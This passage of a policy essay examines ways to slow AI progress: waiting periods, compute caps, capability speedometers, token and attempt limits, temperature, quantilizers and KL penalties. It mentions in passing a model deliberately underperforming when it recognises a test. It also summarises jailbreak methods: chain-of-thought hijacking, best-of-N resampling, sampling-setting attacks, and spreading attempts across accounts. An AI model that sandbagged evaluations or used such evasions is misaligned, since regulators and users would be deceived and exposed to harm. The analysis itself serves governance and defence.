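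On the same assumptions, a 60-day wait would gain 360 days and a 90-day wait 540. The legal version would then provide about the year that Amodei hopes for. But progress would not stop during the wait, because the company could continue research with its previous model. The time lost per generation is closer to:

delay = W × (1 − s₁ / s₂)

Here W is the length of the wait, s₁ is the speed of research with the old model and s₂ is the speed with the new one. If the old model doubles the speed of research and the new one triples it, a 60-day wait delays research by 60 × (1 − 2/3) = 20 days. Over six generations, the delays would add up to 120 days. With 14-day waits, the total would be 28 days.

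Two papers contain more detailed estimates. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) uses modelling by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the project's latest model of an AI takeoff, a period in which AI rapidly speeds up its own development.

| Measure | Estimated delay | Source |
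|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | 84 days until Anthropic loses control, if progress stops during each wait | Häggström |
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks until AI fully automates AI research; about 4 weeks until it can do nearly all white-collar work | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | 37 days until superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
| 60-day wait | 126 days until superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
| 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months until AI fully automates AI research; 3.5 to 5 months until it can do nearly all white-collar work | Lifland |
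| Six-week pretraining delay | 2 to 3 days until dangerous capabilities | Lifland |

The two modelled estimates agree fairly well, but they come from the same family of models, so they are not independent evidence. Lifland also generously assumes that the wait starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in an AI model. The figures are medians of wide distributions.

The pretraining delay has a small effect because Anthropic's researchers can keep improving their methods during the six weeks and then start pretraining with better ones. Lifland suspects the modelling slightly underestimates the effect. Even so, postponing one stage of development has much less effect than slowing the research as a whole.

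None of these waits comes close to a year on the modelled figures, a point Gould and Bostock make against Amodei's own target. A longer wait would help. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues had suggested letting companies use a model for AI research only if it had finished training perhaps nine months earlier. This would slow the loop and also delay the point at which a model able to sabotage research gets the chance to do so.

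### Rivals at home and abroad

A company that waits alone may lose customers to one that doesn't. Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" because leading US companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". The delay can be substantial for the company even if it postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the company loses sales during those six weeks whether or not its researchers keep working.

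Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic adopted 14. The Straits Times attributes the gap to this kind of pressure, including pressure from investors. Anthropic had gone public earlier in November. Häggström rejects competition as an excuse, arguing that a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay doing so, whatever its rivals do.

Some critics also doubt that the warnings are sincere. When Anthropic called for a pause earlier in 2026, just after filing confidentially to sell shares, sceptics suspected that the call was a business strategy, according to Scientific American. The magazine also quotes a critic who thinks Elon Musk, who runs a rival AI business, would never slow down. A law that applied to every leading US company would deal with both problems, because careful companies would avoid the disadvantage of waiting alone and the slowdown would not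 depend on anyone's sincerity. Amodei adds that some agreements between companies to slow down would be legally difficult without government support.

US law would not bind Chinese developers. Parekh reports Amodei's estimate that US companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of China. A wait that set US companies back about four months would cut that lead by a third to two-thirds if Chinese companies kept their present pace.

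Lifland and colleagues argue that slowing US companies would also slow Chinese companies, because the Chinese companies would have less capable models to distil from and less advanced algorithms to steal. Amodei also wants tighter export controls on chips. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees that the US has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions.

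The remaining disagreement is about how much time safety research needs. Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, since authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Lifland believes that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead, and so would require an international agreement. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible while the US tried to negotiate one. A lead of 6 to 12 months covers at least part of the time needed if Amodei is right about the year or two, but no US waiting period will be long enough by itself if Lifland is right.

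### Limiting the compute spent on making AI more capable

The AI Futures Project prefers to limit an input to research, namely computer chips. A company uses its chips for tasks such as answering customers' requests, checking for misuse, running experiments and training new models. If it must use fewer of them to make AI more capable, progress should slow even if its researchers have excellent AI assistants, because they can't test their ideas as quickly.

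*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) begins with disclosure of how an AI company uses its compute. The company records every job on its chips in a database, including the chip type, the number of hours, and details such as the user, the model and the data. It then converts the hours into a common unit, such as hours on an H100, so that ten hours on a slow chip don't count the same as ten hours on a fast one. People and AI classifiers sort the jobs by whether they contribute to capabilities research, and the company estimates how much of its compute is idle. It publishes the resulting shares, and an independent auditor checks them.

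The classification is deliberately broad. Capabilities research includes training stronger models, running experiments on algorithms or data, and generating and filtering training data. The compute used to run AI assistants that help with this work also counts. A job that makes a model both safer and more capable counts as capabilities research. If the company trains on customers' conversations, the compute that produced them counts too.

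One limit is a cap on the share of its compute that a company may use for capabilities research. In Larsen and Dean's example, 64% of a company's compute goes to capabilities research and only 4% to other research, such as safety. In one version, the company cuts the capabilities share to about 20%. It moves most of the freed compute to customers, whose share rises from 19% to 51%, and increases safety research and misuse checks to 11% each.

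Moving compute from research to serving customers is less painful for a company than shutting chips down, since serving customers brings in money. Leicht notes that Mark Zuckerberg had suggested doing this with some of Meta's compute. A company may still resist if it expects a better model to earn more than extra capacity for the current one.

Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion, the runaway stage of RSI, by a year. The estimate assumes that companies start on time and cannot move much capabilities research into other categories. It also depends on how fast AI would otherwise speed up its own development. Larsen and Dean aren't very confident in the details of their proposal.

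The cap would slow capabilities research only temporarily, because a company's total compute keeps growing. A company that cuts the share of its compute spent on this research from 64% to 15% has about 4.3 times less compute for it. The AI Futures Project's takeoff model assumes that total compute grows by about 180% a year, or 2.8-fold. At that rate, 15% of the larger supply equals 64% of the original one after roughly 17 months. To keep research at the reduced level, a regulator would have to lower the percentage every year or set a limit in chip-hours instead.

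The takeoff model also contains less certain assumptions. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) presents a variant of the model that separates two research skills. One is choosing small experiments whose results carry over to large models, which gives quick feedback and so suits AI training. The other is knowing whether a better test score means a more useful model, which is harder to check.

If AI improves equally fast at both skills, this variant predicts that AI will be able to do nearly all white-collar work by June 2027, close to the original model's median of July 2027. If it improves at a sixth of that rate on the harder skill, the date moves to February 2029. This assumption alone shifts the forecast by 20 months, more than the delay expected from the cap, so a one-year estimate of that delay is best read as an order of magnitude.

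Larsen and Dean do not expect a year to be enough to prevent an AI takeover. They would use the year to prepare a more durable system, such as the one in *AI 2040*, an AI Futures Project scenario in which governments delay superintelligence until 2040 and make all AI research public.

### Input limits, safety gates and speed limits

Leicht would use three kinds of pacing in sequence. *Input limits* restrict resources such as compute. *Safety gates* stop development until a model meets a safety standard. *Speed limits* cap how much progress is allowed at a time. The compute cap is an input limit, and Amodei's proposal to block models whose safety lags behind their capabilities is a safety gate.

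Input limits are popular because they are easy to measure and agree on, but Leicht considers them fairly easy to game. He warns that most forms of pacing are currently almost unworkable. If nobody develops a better method, he expects frightened politicians to use a crude one, such as closing a lab or banning new models.

Safety gates address the danger more directly, but someone has to judge how dangerous a model is. Lifland and colleagues give the example of a rule requiring companies to keep the existential risk they impose below 1% per month. A constant 1% a month would still add up to more than 11% over a year. Outside assessors would also have to tell 1% from 2%, which nobody can do reliably for an event that has never happened. The researchers regard such a rule as the ideal in the long run, but they would start with simpler measures because the rule needs more preparation and leaves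 more room for abuse or incompetence.

OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman have suggested limiting the level of capability as well. Reece quotes their proposal for "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". They would raise the limits as safety methods and human abilities improved. This would tie the pace of AI to the pace of safety research, but it would require a way to measure how smart a system is.

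### Whether anyone can measure the speed

Congress may soon have to decide what a legal limit on AI progress would measure. In November 2026, three members of the House of Representatives released an outline of the SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan bill for frontier AI. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes required safety frameworks, incident reports, civil penalties and emergency authority to stop dangerous models. Transformer reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) that the discussion draft would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of the draft's measures would not take effect for 18 months.

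METR's time horizon is the best-known candidate for a speedometer. METR finds out how long skilled people take to complete a set of mostly software tasks, then gives the tasks to a model. The model's time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which the model succeeds half the time. A model with a four-hour horizon completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person four hours, though the model itself may not take four hours.

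In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that time horizons double about every 3.6 months. If H₀ is the horizon today, the horizon after t months is:

H = H₀ × 2^(t / 3.6)

This makes it possible to compare the proposed delays with the recent speed of progress:

| Period | Growth in time horizon at that rate |
|---|---|
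| 14 days | 9% |
| 60 days | 46% |
| 90 days | 77% |
| 9 months | 5.7-fold |
| 18 months | 32-fold |

With a nine-month lag, companies would therefore do research with models that have less than a fifth of the newest models' time horizon. Time horizons would double five times in the 18 months before most of the SAFE AI Act's measures began. Under the AI Futures Project's median forecast, AI could do nearly all white-collar work well before then.

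A regulator could set a speed limit on time horizons, for example by allowing a company's best model to double its horizon no more than once a year. But the measured horizon depends on the tasks used. METR put the leading horizon at about one hour in March 2025 and now finds up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. That implies a doubling every 4.2 months, or about sevenfold growth a year, while a slightly shorter doubling time of 3.6 months would mean tenfold growth. The comparison is crude because the tasks changed, but a regulator would also have to change the tasks as models outgrew them.

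Measurement is getting harder, partly because models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimisation tasks. These tasks are therefore becoming less useful for telling strong models apart. Harder tasks take people longer to complete. At the recent rate, a time horizon of 27 hours would reach about 270 hours in a year. Timing one person on a task of that length would take nearly seven working weeks, so the test might be out of date before it was ready.

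Many important tasks also have no answer that a program can check. METR found that models are improving on these tasks too. But judging a research plan, for example, takes an expert's time, and experts may disagree. If AI improves faster on work that is easy to check, as ronbodkin assumes, a speedometer that relies on checkable tasks will overstate progress in research as a whole. It could also miss a sudden gain in AI's judgement.

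Measuring speed is harder than measuring capability because it takes two measurements, and both contain errors. Suppose each time horizon could be wrong by a factor of 1.5 in either direction. Over three months at the recent rate, true growth is 1.8-fold, but measured growth could be anything from a 20% fall to a fourfold rise, so a regulator couldn't tell whether a company had broken the limit. Over a year, the same errors give a range of about 4.5- to 23-fold. That is enough to show rapid growth, but only after the models have been built.

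Lifland and colleagues would combine many tests into a single score, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, and keep some of the tests private so that companies can't train for them. They would use the score to adjust compute limits over time. This is a more realistic use of such a rough measure than enforcing a strict cap on capability growth, where any measurement error could result in a violation. A regulator can correct a badly set compute share at the next review.

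### Research under another name and understated capabilities

Any limit on capabilities research gives companies a reason to call that research something else. Even for honest researchers, the boundary between capabilities and safety research is unclear. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, grew partly out of safety research and also made chatbots far more useful. During Anthropic's 14 days, a safety team could use the new model to write better tests for dishonesty, and another team could later use those tests to train a more capable model.

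Larsen and Dean's broad definition would cover this case, because work with both effects counts towards the cap. But useful safety research would then have to compete with capabilities research for the same 15%. Lifland and colleagues instead suggest that companies spend at least 70% of their compute on serving customers and at least 25% on safety research, which would leave at most 5% for everything else. The company would have to publish nearly all code and results from the safety share. Auditors would not need to decide what counts as safety, since a company would gain little by hiding a valuable discovery in work that its competitors can read.

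Publication could still spread a discovery that makes AI more capable, including to developers abroad. It is better at limiting a company that wants an advantage over its rivals than at limiting a speed-up of the whole field.

A company could also disguise research compute as customer compute by selling access to a friendly firm that does AI research and then buying back the results. Or it could leave some chips out of its records. For these reasons, Larsen and Dean consider audited disclosure useful for almost any form of pacing. Metering built into chips could give auditors a record that the company doesn't control.

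A waiting period applies only to a model that is significantly more capable or advances the frontier, so a company gains by making a new model look less capable than it is. The company could test the model with poor tools or too little time, or release improvements in steps that are each too small to count. Ten successive improvements of 10% compound to a 2.6-fold gain. The model might also do badly on purpose if it recognised the test.

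Companies usually have the opposite incentive, because they want customers to think highly of their products. A gap between the score a company gives regulators and the one it advertises would be easy to spot. But a company doesn't advertise a model it only uses internally, and that model can help with its research for months. The evaluators that Amodei wants inside each company would have a better chance of noticing a misleading score, since they could watch how researchers use the model and compare it with earlier ones.

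A rule based on age avoids some of these problems. If companies may use only models that finished training at least nine months ago for AI research, nobody has to prove that a new model is more capable. An auditor needs to know when a model's training ended and whether anyone has used it for AI research. A date is much easier to check than a level of intelligence, though both facts can be hard to establish when a company updates its models continuously and thousands of agents use them every day.

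## Limits on reasoning length, number of attempts and sampling

Slowing research affects future models. An operator (whoever runs a model) can also limit a finished model by restricting how it generates answers. These limits are far easier to adjust than a cap on training compute, because the operator can change them between requests.

### How a model produces an answer

A language model writes one token at a time. It calculates a score for every token in its vocabulary based on the text so far, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities. The software running the model then draws a token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Engineers call the random draw sampling, and it is why the same question can get different answers.

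An operator can cap the length of the output. Many models write out intermediate steps before they answer. The operator can cap these reasoning tokens separately or choose an effort setting, such as "low" or "high", that influences how long the model reasons. A limit on attempts restricts how many times a user may try the same task.

Other settings change the random draw of each token. Temperature makes unlikely tokens more or less likely, while a cut-off removes them. A common cut-off, top-p, keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to at least p. If four tokens have probabilities of 60%, 25%, 10% and 5%, a top-p of 0.9 removes the last one, and the software rescales the others to 63%, 26% and 11%.

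### How scores rise with the token budget

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the security company Irregular gave AI agents much larger token budgets than usual on hacking tasks. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, reports that each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. When the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens, the agents solved about another 8% of AISI's tasks.

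A model with 100 billion active parameters would need only about 10¹⁹ FLOP to process 50 million tokens, a millionth of the EU's training threshold. The average AISI run at the 50-million-token limit cost around $10.

Because success grows with the logarithm of the budget, a modest cut in tokens has little effect. In AISI's illustration, a model succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million, a gain of 25 points over 4.6 doublings, or about 5.4 points per doubling. Halving the 50-million-token budget would lower the success rate only to about 25%. To lower it to 5%, the operator would have to cut the budget by a factor of 25.

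This pattern probably arises because longer tasks need more tokens. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability* (July 2026), agents need thousands of tokens for something a person could do in a minute, millions for an hour's work and billions for a week's. Each increase in the budget makes another group of tasks feasible. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) derives the same logarithmic pattern mathematically by treating reasoning as a random path through a network of skills.

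A token cap therefore works roughly as a cap on the length of the task. AISI estimated that the longest hacking tasks leading models complete 80% of the time would take a person about 2 hours when the models have 2.5 million tokens, and about 14 hours when they have 50 million. One of AISI's tests, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a computer network that would take an expert about 20 hours. No model finished it with a budget below 30 million tokens, so a 10-million-token cap would have stopped all of them from finishing.

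Such a cap would restrict models less as they improved. OpenAI says in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that its November 2026 models deliver better results on demanding tasks with fewer output tokens. An operator would have to keep lowering the cap to preserve its effect, as a regulator would with a cap on training compute.

### Which tasks a token cap would affect

The effect of a cap varies greatly between tasks. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tested six models from OpenAI and Anthropic with budgets well above what evaluators normally use. The table shows the average gain.

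| Test | Usual budget, tokens | Larger budget, tokens | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

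The averages for mathematics and expert questions don't show the large differences between models, and the mathematics test had only 12 problems. Gains on the two software tests were small partly because their starting budgets were already large. AISI reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on those tests by about 25%. But HealthBench scores barely changed even though the budget grew more than 600-fold.

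AISI suggests that extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or testing whether an attack succeeds. A token cap is therefore more selective than a cap on training compute. A cap of 100,000 tokens per task would hardly affect a medical chatbot but would prevent most long hacking attempts.

A cap might also hinder attackers more than defenders. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) compared security agents on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, and on BOTS v1, which tests defensive investigation. Agents succeeded at more of the hacking as spending rose, but extra spending didn't meaningfully improve their defensive work. But the comparison covers only one kind of defence. Defenders also search their own software for flaws before attackers find them, and a cap would make that harder too.

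Changing the token limit may have no effect on how well weaker models perform. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), a model identified only as Model E hit its 2.5-million-token limit on about 81% of the Cybench tasks it failed, but much higher limits barely improved its results. It appeared to use its tokens without getting closer to a solution.

Near the minimum a task requires, however, a small change in the limit can have a large effect. *Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation* (2026) describes an agent that succeeded in 1 of 48 runs with a cap of 115,000 output tokens and in 32 of 62 with twice that cap. In four further runs, the instructions still gave the lower cap but the software enforced the higher one, and the agent succeeded every time. The improvement therefore came from the cap the software enforced rather than the one in the instructions.

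### How a different setup can cancel out a reasoning limit

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games without instructions. A player has to explore each game, work out the goal and plan how to reach it. According to figures from ARC Prize, the test's organiser, quoted in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. Changing the software around the model thus raised its score by almost 30 points.

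The earlier GPT-6 Astra shows how this change interacts with a limit on reasoning. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from September 2026, gives the model's scores and the total cost of each test at different effort settings:

| Reasoning effort | Score, standard setup | Score, adapted setup | Cost, standard setup | Cost, adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
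| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

Reasoning effort seems to limit the model's score effectively on the standard setup, but it has almost no effect on the adapted one. On the standard setup, reducing effort from maximum to low cuts the score by more than two-thirds, although turning reasoning off doubles it from its low-effort level. With reasoning off on the adapted setup, the model scores 34 points higher than at maximum effort on the standard setup, and the test costs less.

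The standard setup carries forward only the notes the model saves. The adapted setup also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and summarizes long conversations, a technique called compaction. On games it solved with both setups, the model used 49% fewer tokens with the adapted one.

OpenAI had already found a similar effect with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* explains that the original setup deleted the oldest text when the context window filled up, so the model lost track of what it had learned. With compaction, the model scored higher and used fewer output tokens.

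Anyone able to rewrite the scaffolding, the software around the model, could recover nearly all the performance that GPT-6 Astra loses under a reasoning cap, without exceeding the cap. A regulator who tested the model only on the standard setup might miss this and conclude that the cap would keep it weak. The recovery may be smaller in messier work, because ARC-AGI-3's games have fixed rules and clear goals. Even so, the reliability of a reasoning limit depends on how well the operator controls the scaffolding.

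### Whether longer reasoning makes misuse easier

A cap on reasoning limits what a model can do for a malicious user, but it also leaves the model less room to recognise that a request is malicious. Zaremba and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025). When they let the company's early reasoning models reason for longer, the success rate of many attacks fell towards zero. Longer reasoning helped less reliably when the rules were open to interpretation.

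Later in 2025, Zhao and colleagues described an attack that exploits a model's long reasoning. In *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking*, they placed a harmful request after long, harmless puzzles, and the attack worked 94% to 100% of the time on four leading models.

These results are compatible because the reasoning tokens served different purposes. In OpenAI's experiments, extra reasoning gave the model a chance to consider its rules. In the hijacking attack, the model used its reasoning on puzzles and became less likely to refuse. Reasoning length is therefore a poor proxy for resistance to misuse, and an operator who lowers a reasoning cap should retest whether the model still refuses harmful requests.

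### Why repeated attempts add up

Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer with probability p each time a user asks for one. It fails to do so with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is:

success = 1 − (1 − p)^k

| Attempts | Success if p = 1% | Success if p = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.1% |
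| 10 | 9.6% | 1% |
| 100 | 63% | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | More than 99.99% | 63% |

If a developer makes a dangerous answer ten times rarer, an attacker needs about ten times as many attempts to get one. That may not be much of an obstacle for a program that sends requests automatically. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024), Hughes and colleagues sent up to 10,000 slightly altered versions of each harmful request. They got at least one harmful answer for 89% of the original requests with GPT-4o and 78% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

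A cap on attempts gives a simple bound. The chance of at least one success can never exceed the sum of the chances of the individual attempts, even if the attempts are not independent:

success ≤ k × p

If each attempt has a probability p of success, and p is at most 1%, the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is at most 10%. This bound assumes that p stays at or below 1% even after the attacker learns from earlier failures. Using it also requires knowing p, and measuring a probability of one in a million takes millions of trials.

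The formula for independent attempts can overstate the danger. An average success rate of 1% might mean that one request in a hundred always works and the rest never do, in which case repeating a request would change nothing. Models also tend to stop producing new answers. On three of the five tests that McFadyen and colleagues ran with repeated submissions, the models achieved 90% of their total gain within four submissions. At least 92% of the unsuccessful runs on those tests ended because the models kept giving essentially the same answer.

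Feedback makes further attempts more useful. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions raised the success rate by 25 percentage points when the models learned whether each answer was correct, but by only 9 percentage points when they did not. An operator can withhold this feedback in an exam, but not in a real attack on a computer, where the attacker can see whether each attempt got in.

Dividing one long run into many short ones can get around a cap on tokens per run, but how much this helps depends on the task. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long run with ten short runs that used the same total budget, counting the ten as a success if any of them succeeded. The short runs raised the score on Humanity's Last Exam from 42% to 61%, but on FrontierMath only from 62.5% to 65.3%. Some of the newest models did worse on FrontierMath with short runs because its problems require long, connected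 work.

A user can preserve that connection by asking the model to summarise its progress before each run ends and pasting the summary into the next. McFadyen and colleagues' software did something similar within a single run, replacing old text with a summary once the conversation passed 130,000 tokens. A cap per conversation therefore needs a matching cap per user.

### Many accounts and downloaded models

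A cap per user only works if the operator can tell users apart. If each account gets ten attempts and each attempt has a 1% chance of success, someone with ten accounts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, and someone with 46 accounts has a 99% chance. The operator can make this harder by verifying identities or by looking for similar requests from different accounts. But an attacker can reword the requests and spread them across companies that do not share records.

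A user who downloads a model can within seconds change the output length, number of attempts and temperature, because these settings are in the software that runs the model. Unless the chips impose a limit, the only remaining restriction is cost.

That cost can be low. In *Cybersecurity Is Proof of Work*, Crosley quotes AISI's July 2026 prices for a 100-million-token attempt at one of its simulated network attacks. An attempt cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a model that anyone can download. At the lower price, a hundred attempts cost $119. However, none of the priced models completed the attack, and repeated attempts help only if each has some chance of success.

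The average cost of a success is the cost of each attempt divided by its probability of success. At $10 per attempt and a 1% chance of success, that is $1,000. This might deter someone who wants to attack thousands of small targets for profit, but not someone who needs a single success against a valuable one.

Ord (2025) draws a similar distinction for stolen models in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*. A thief who wants to offer a model to millions of customers still has to pay to run it, so the theft is worth less when good performance requires a lot of run-time compute. But a person who wants help with a chemical or biological weapon may need high performance on only a few tasks, and can spend heavily on each one. This increases the number of models capable enough to be dangerous.

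### What temperature changes

If a model gives token i a score zᵢ, the software calculates its probability with the softmax formula:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

T is the temperature, and the sum runs over all the tokens. Dividing the scores by a small number exaggerates the differences between them, while dividing by a large number shrinks them. With only two tokens, one with a score of 2 and the other with a score of 0, the results are:

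| Temperature | Likelier token | Other token | Likelier token chosen ten times in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 98% | 2% | 83% |
| 1 | 88% | 12% | 28% |
| 2 | 73% | 27% | 4% |

As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of the more likely token approaches 100%. Operators can set the temperature to exactly zero, which makes the software skip the random draw and always take the token with the highest score. Temperature matters more in long texts because small differences accumulate, as the last column shows.

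There is little evidence that temperature works as a limit on capability. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* found only one significant effect of temperature, with Model E doing worse at higher settings. A very high temperature would turn any model's output into nonsense, but it would also make the model useless to legitimate users.

The effect on safety depends on which answer the model already prefers. Suppose that in the two-token example the likelier token begins a refusal and the other begins a harmful answer. Lowering the temperature from 2 to 0.5 cuts the chance of the harmful answer from 27% to 2%. But if an attacker has reworded the request so that the harmful answer has the higher score, the same change raises its chance from 73% to 98%. *A low temperature makes the model's preferred answer more consistent, whether or not that answer is safe.*

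In *Catastrophic Jailbreak of Open-source LLMs via Exploiting Generation* (2023), Huang and colleagues tried different temperatures and sampling cut-offs on 11 downloadable models and raised the rate of harmful answers from 0% to more than 95%. A developer that tests a model at only one temperature can miss failures that appear at others.

Low temperature does help against repeated attempts. At zero, sending the same request a hundred times should produce nearly the same answer each time, so the attacker gains almost nothing by repeating it. Hughes and colleagues' method gets around this by slightly altering each request. Predictability can also make accidents worse, because a thousand copies of an agent in the same situation will tend to make the same mistake at once.

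### Quantilizers

Temperature and cut-offs favour likely tokens, but operators usually want useful answers, so a common approach is to generate many candidates, score them and choose the best. If the scoring method has a flaw, the highest-scoring candidate may be one that exploits it. For example, an agent scored on reducing customer complaints might get its highest score by deleting the complaints.

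Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed a more cautious rule in *Quantilizers* (2016). A quantilizer starts from a base distribution, which gives the probability that a trusted source, such as a careful employee, would choose each possible action. It ranks the actions by score and keeps the best ones until their base probabilities add up to a fraction q. Then it picks one of them at random, weighted by base probability.

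Suppose the trusted employee is equally likely to choose any of 1,000 plans, and q is 1%. The quantilizer picks at random from the ten highest-scoring plans. If one of those ten would be a disaster, the quantilizer has a 10% chance of choosing it, compared with 0.1% for the employee. A system that always takes the highest-scoring plan would be certain to choose the disastrous one if it scored highest.

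Taylor's main result limits how much worse than the trusted source a quantilizer can be. Let γ(a) be the base probability of an action a, Q(a) the probability that the quantilizer chooses it and c(a) its cost. The actions that the quantilizer keeps have a total base probability of q, so dividing each one's probability by q makes the total 1 again. All other actions get a probability of zero. (If an action falls across the boundary, the quantilizer keeps only part of its probability.) For every action, this means:

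Q(a) ≤ γ(a) / q

Multiplying both sides by the cost and adding up over all actions gives:

Σ Q(a) c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ γ(a) c(a)

The left side is the quantilizer's expected cost, and the sum on the right is the base distribution's expected cost. The quantilizer's expected cost is therefore at most 1/q times the base cost. If the trusted source would cause a catastrophe once in a million choices, a quantilizer with q = 1% would cause one at most once in 10,000.

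This result is attractive because nobody has to know in advance which actions are harmful. The bound holds even if the score is badly flawed. The operator can also adjust q much like the set speed on a limiter. Raising it towards 100% makes the system behave more like the trusted source, and lowering it gives the score more influence.

The proof assumes that no cost is negative, since otherwise a large benefit in one place could hide a large harm in another. It also assumes that the software actually samples from the stated distribution, and that an action has the same cost when the quantilizer takes it as when the trusted source does. This last assumption can fail because an email that is harmless when an employee sends it once may do harm when a million copies of an agent send it on the same day.

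Above all, the base distribution has to be safe enough. If it causes a catastrophe once in 50 choices, the upper bound on the probability of catastrophe at q = 1% is 200%, which rules out nothing. A language model trained on human writing is an obvious candidate for the base distribution, but human writing includes scams and instructions for making weapons, and a malicious request makes the model more likely to produce such text.

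The bound also weakens over many decisions. If an agent quantilizes each of six steps separately with q = 10%, a particular harmful sequence can become up to 10⁶ times as likely as under the base distribution. Quantilizing the whole six-step plan at once keeps the factor at 10, but requires a trusted distribution over entire plans. Even a risk of one in 10,000 per use gives about a 63% chance of at least one harmful outcome over 10,000 independent uses.

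Picking the best of N samples from the base distribution gives a similar guarantee. An action can be picked only if it is among the N samples, and the chance of that is at most N times its base probability. The expected harm from the best of 100 samples is therefore at most 100 times that of a single sample, the same factor as for a quantilizer with q = 1%. Capping N limits how far a flawed score can push the system away from its base distribution.

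### Penalties for moving away from a reference model

AI developers commonly use a related method during reinforcement learning. The training algorithm rewards a model for high-scoring answers but subtracts a penalty when its probabilities move away from those of a reference model, usually an earlier version of the same model. If π is the new distribution, γ the reference and r(a) the score of an answer, the algorithm tries to maximise:

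average score − β × Σ π(a) ln(π(a) / γ(a))

The sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. The setting β is the weight of the penalty. The best solution makes each π(a) proportional to γ(a) × exp(r(a) / β), so β works much like a temperature. A high value keeps the model close to the reference, while a low value lets it move further away to get a higher score.

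KL divergence is an average over all answers, so keeping it small does not give the same protection as a quantilizer. Suppose the reference model gives a catastrophic answer once in a million times and the new model gives it 10% of the time. If the relative probabilities of all other answers stay the same, the divergence is:

0.1 × ln(0.1 / 0.000001) + 0.9 × ln(0.9 / 0.999999) ≈ 1.06

A quantilizer with q = 1% has a divergence of ln(1 / 0.01) ≈ 4.6 from its base distribution, more than four times as much, but it would give the catastrophic answer at most once in 10,000 times. The more dangerous system is therefore closer to its reference by the usual measure.

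This can happen in training when a flaw in the scoring method gives a bad answer an enormous score. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if extreme scoring errors are common enough, a model can get an arbitrarily high score with very little KL divergence from the reference model, while being no more useful than that model.

Limiting the range of possible scores restores a bound. If the highest and lowest scores differ by R, the best solution makes no answer more than exp(R / β) times as likely as under the reference model. With R / β = 4.6, that factor is about 100, the same as for the 1% quantilizer. Training may not find the best solution, so the finished model may exceed this bound.

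The penalty nevertheless takes less compute to use, because the developer applies it during training and it adds no compute when the model answers. Approximating a 1% quantilizer takes about 100 candidates for each answer, so every request needs about 100 times as much compute. Someone with a copy of the model can avoid either restriction, by skipping the selection step or by fine-tuning the model without the penalty.

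## Slowing the chips that run a model

A user who downloads a model can remove any limit set in software, but a limit built into the chip would be much harder to remove. Hardware that slows a model is also the closest AI equivalent of a truck's speed limiter, because it lowers an actual speed, measured in tokens or operations per second.

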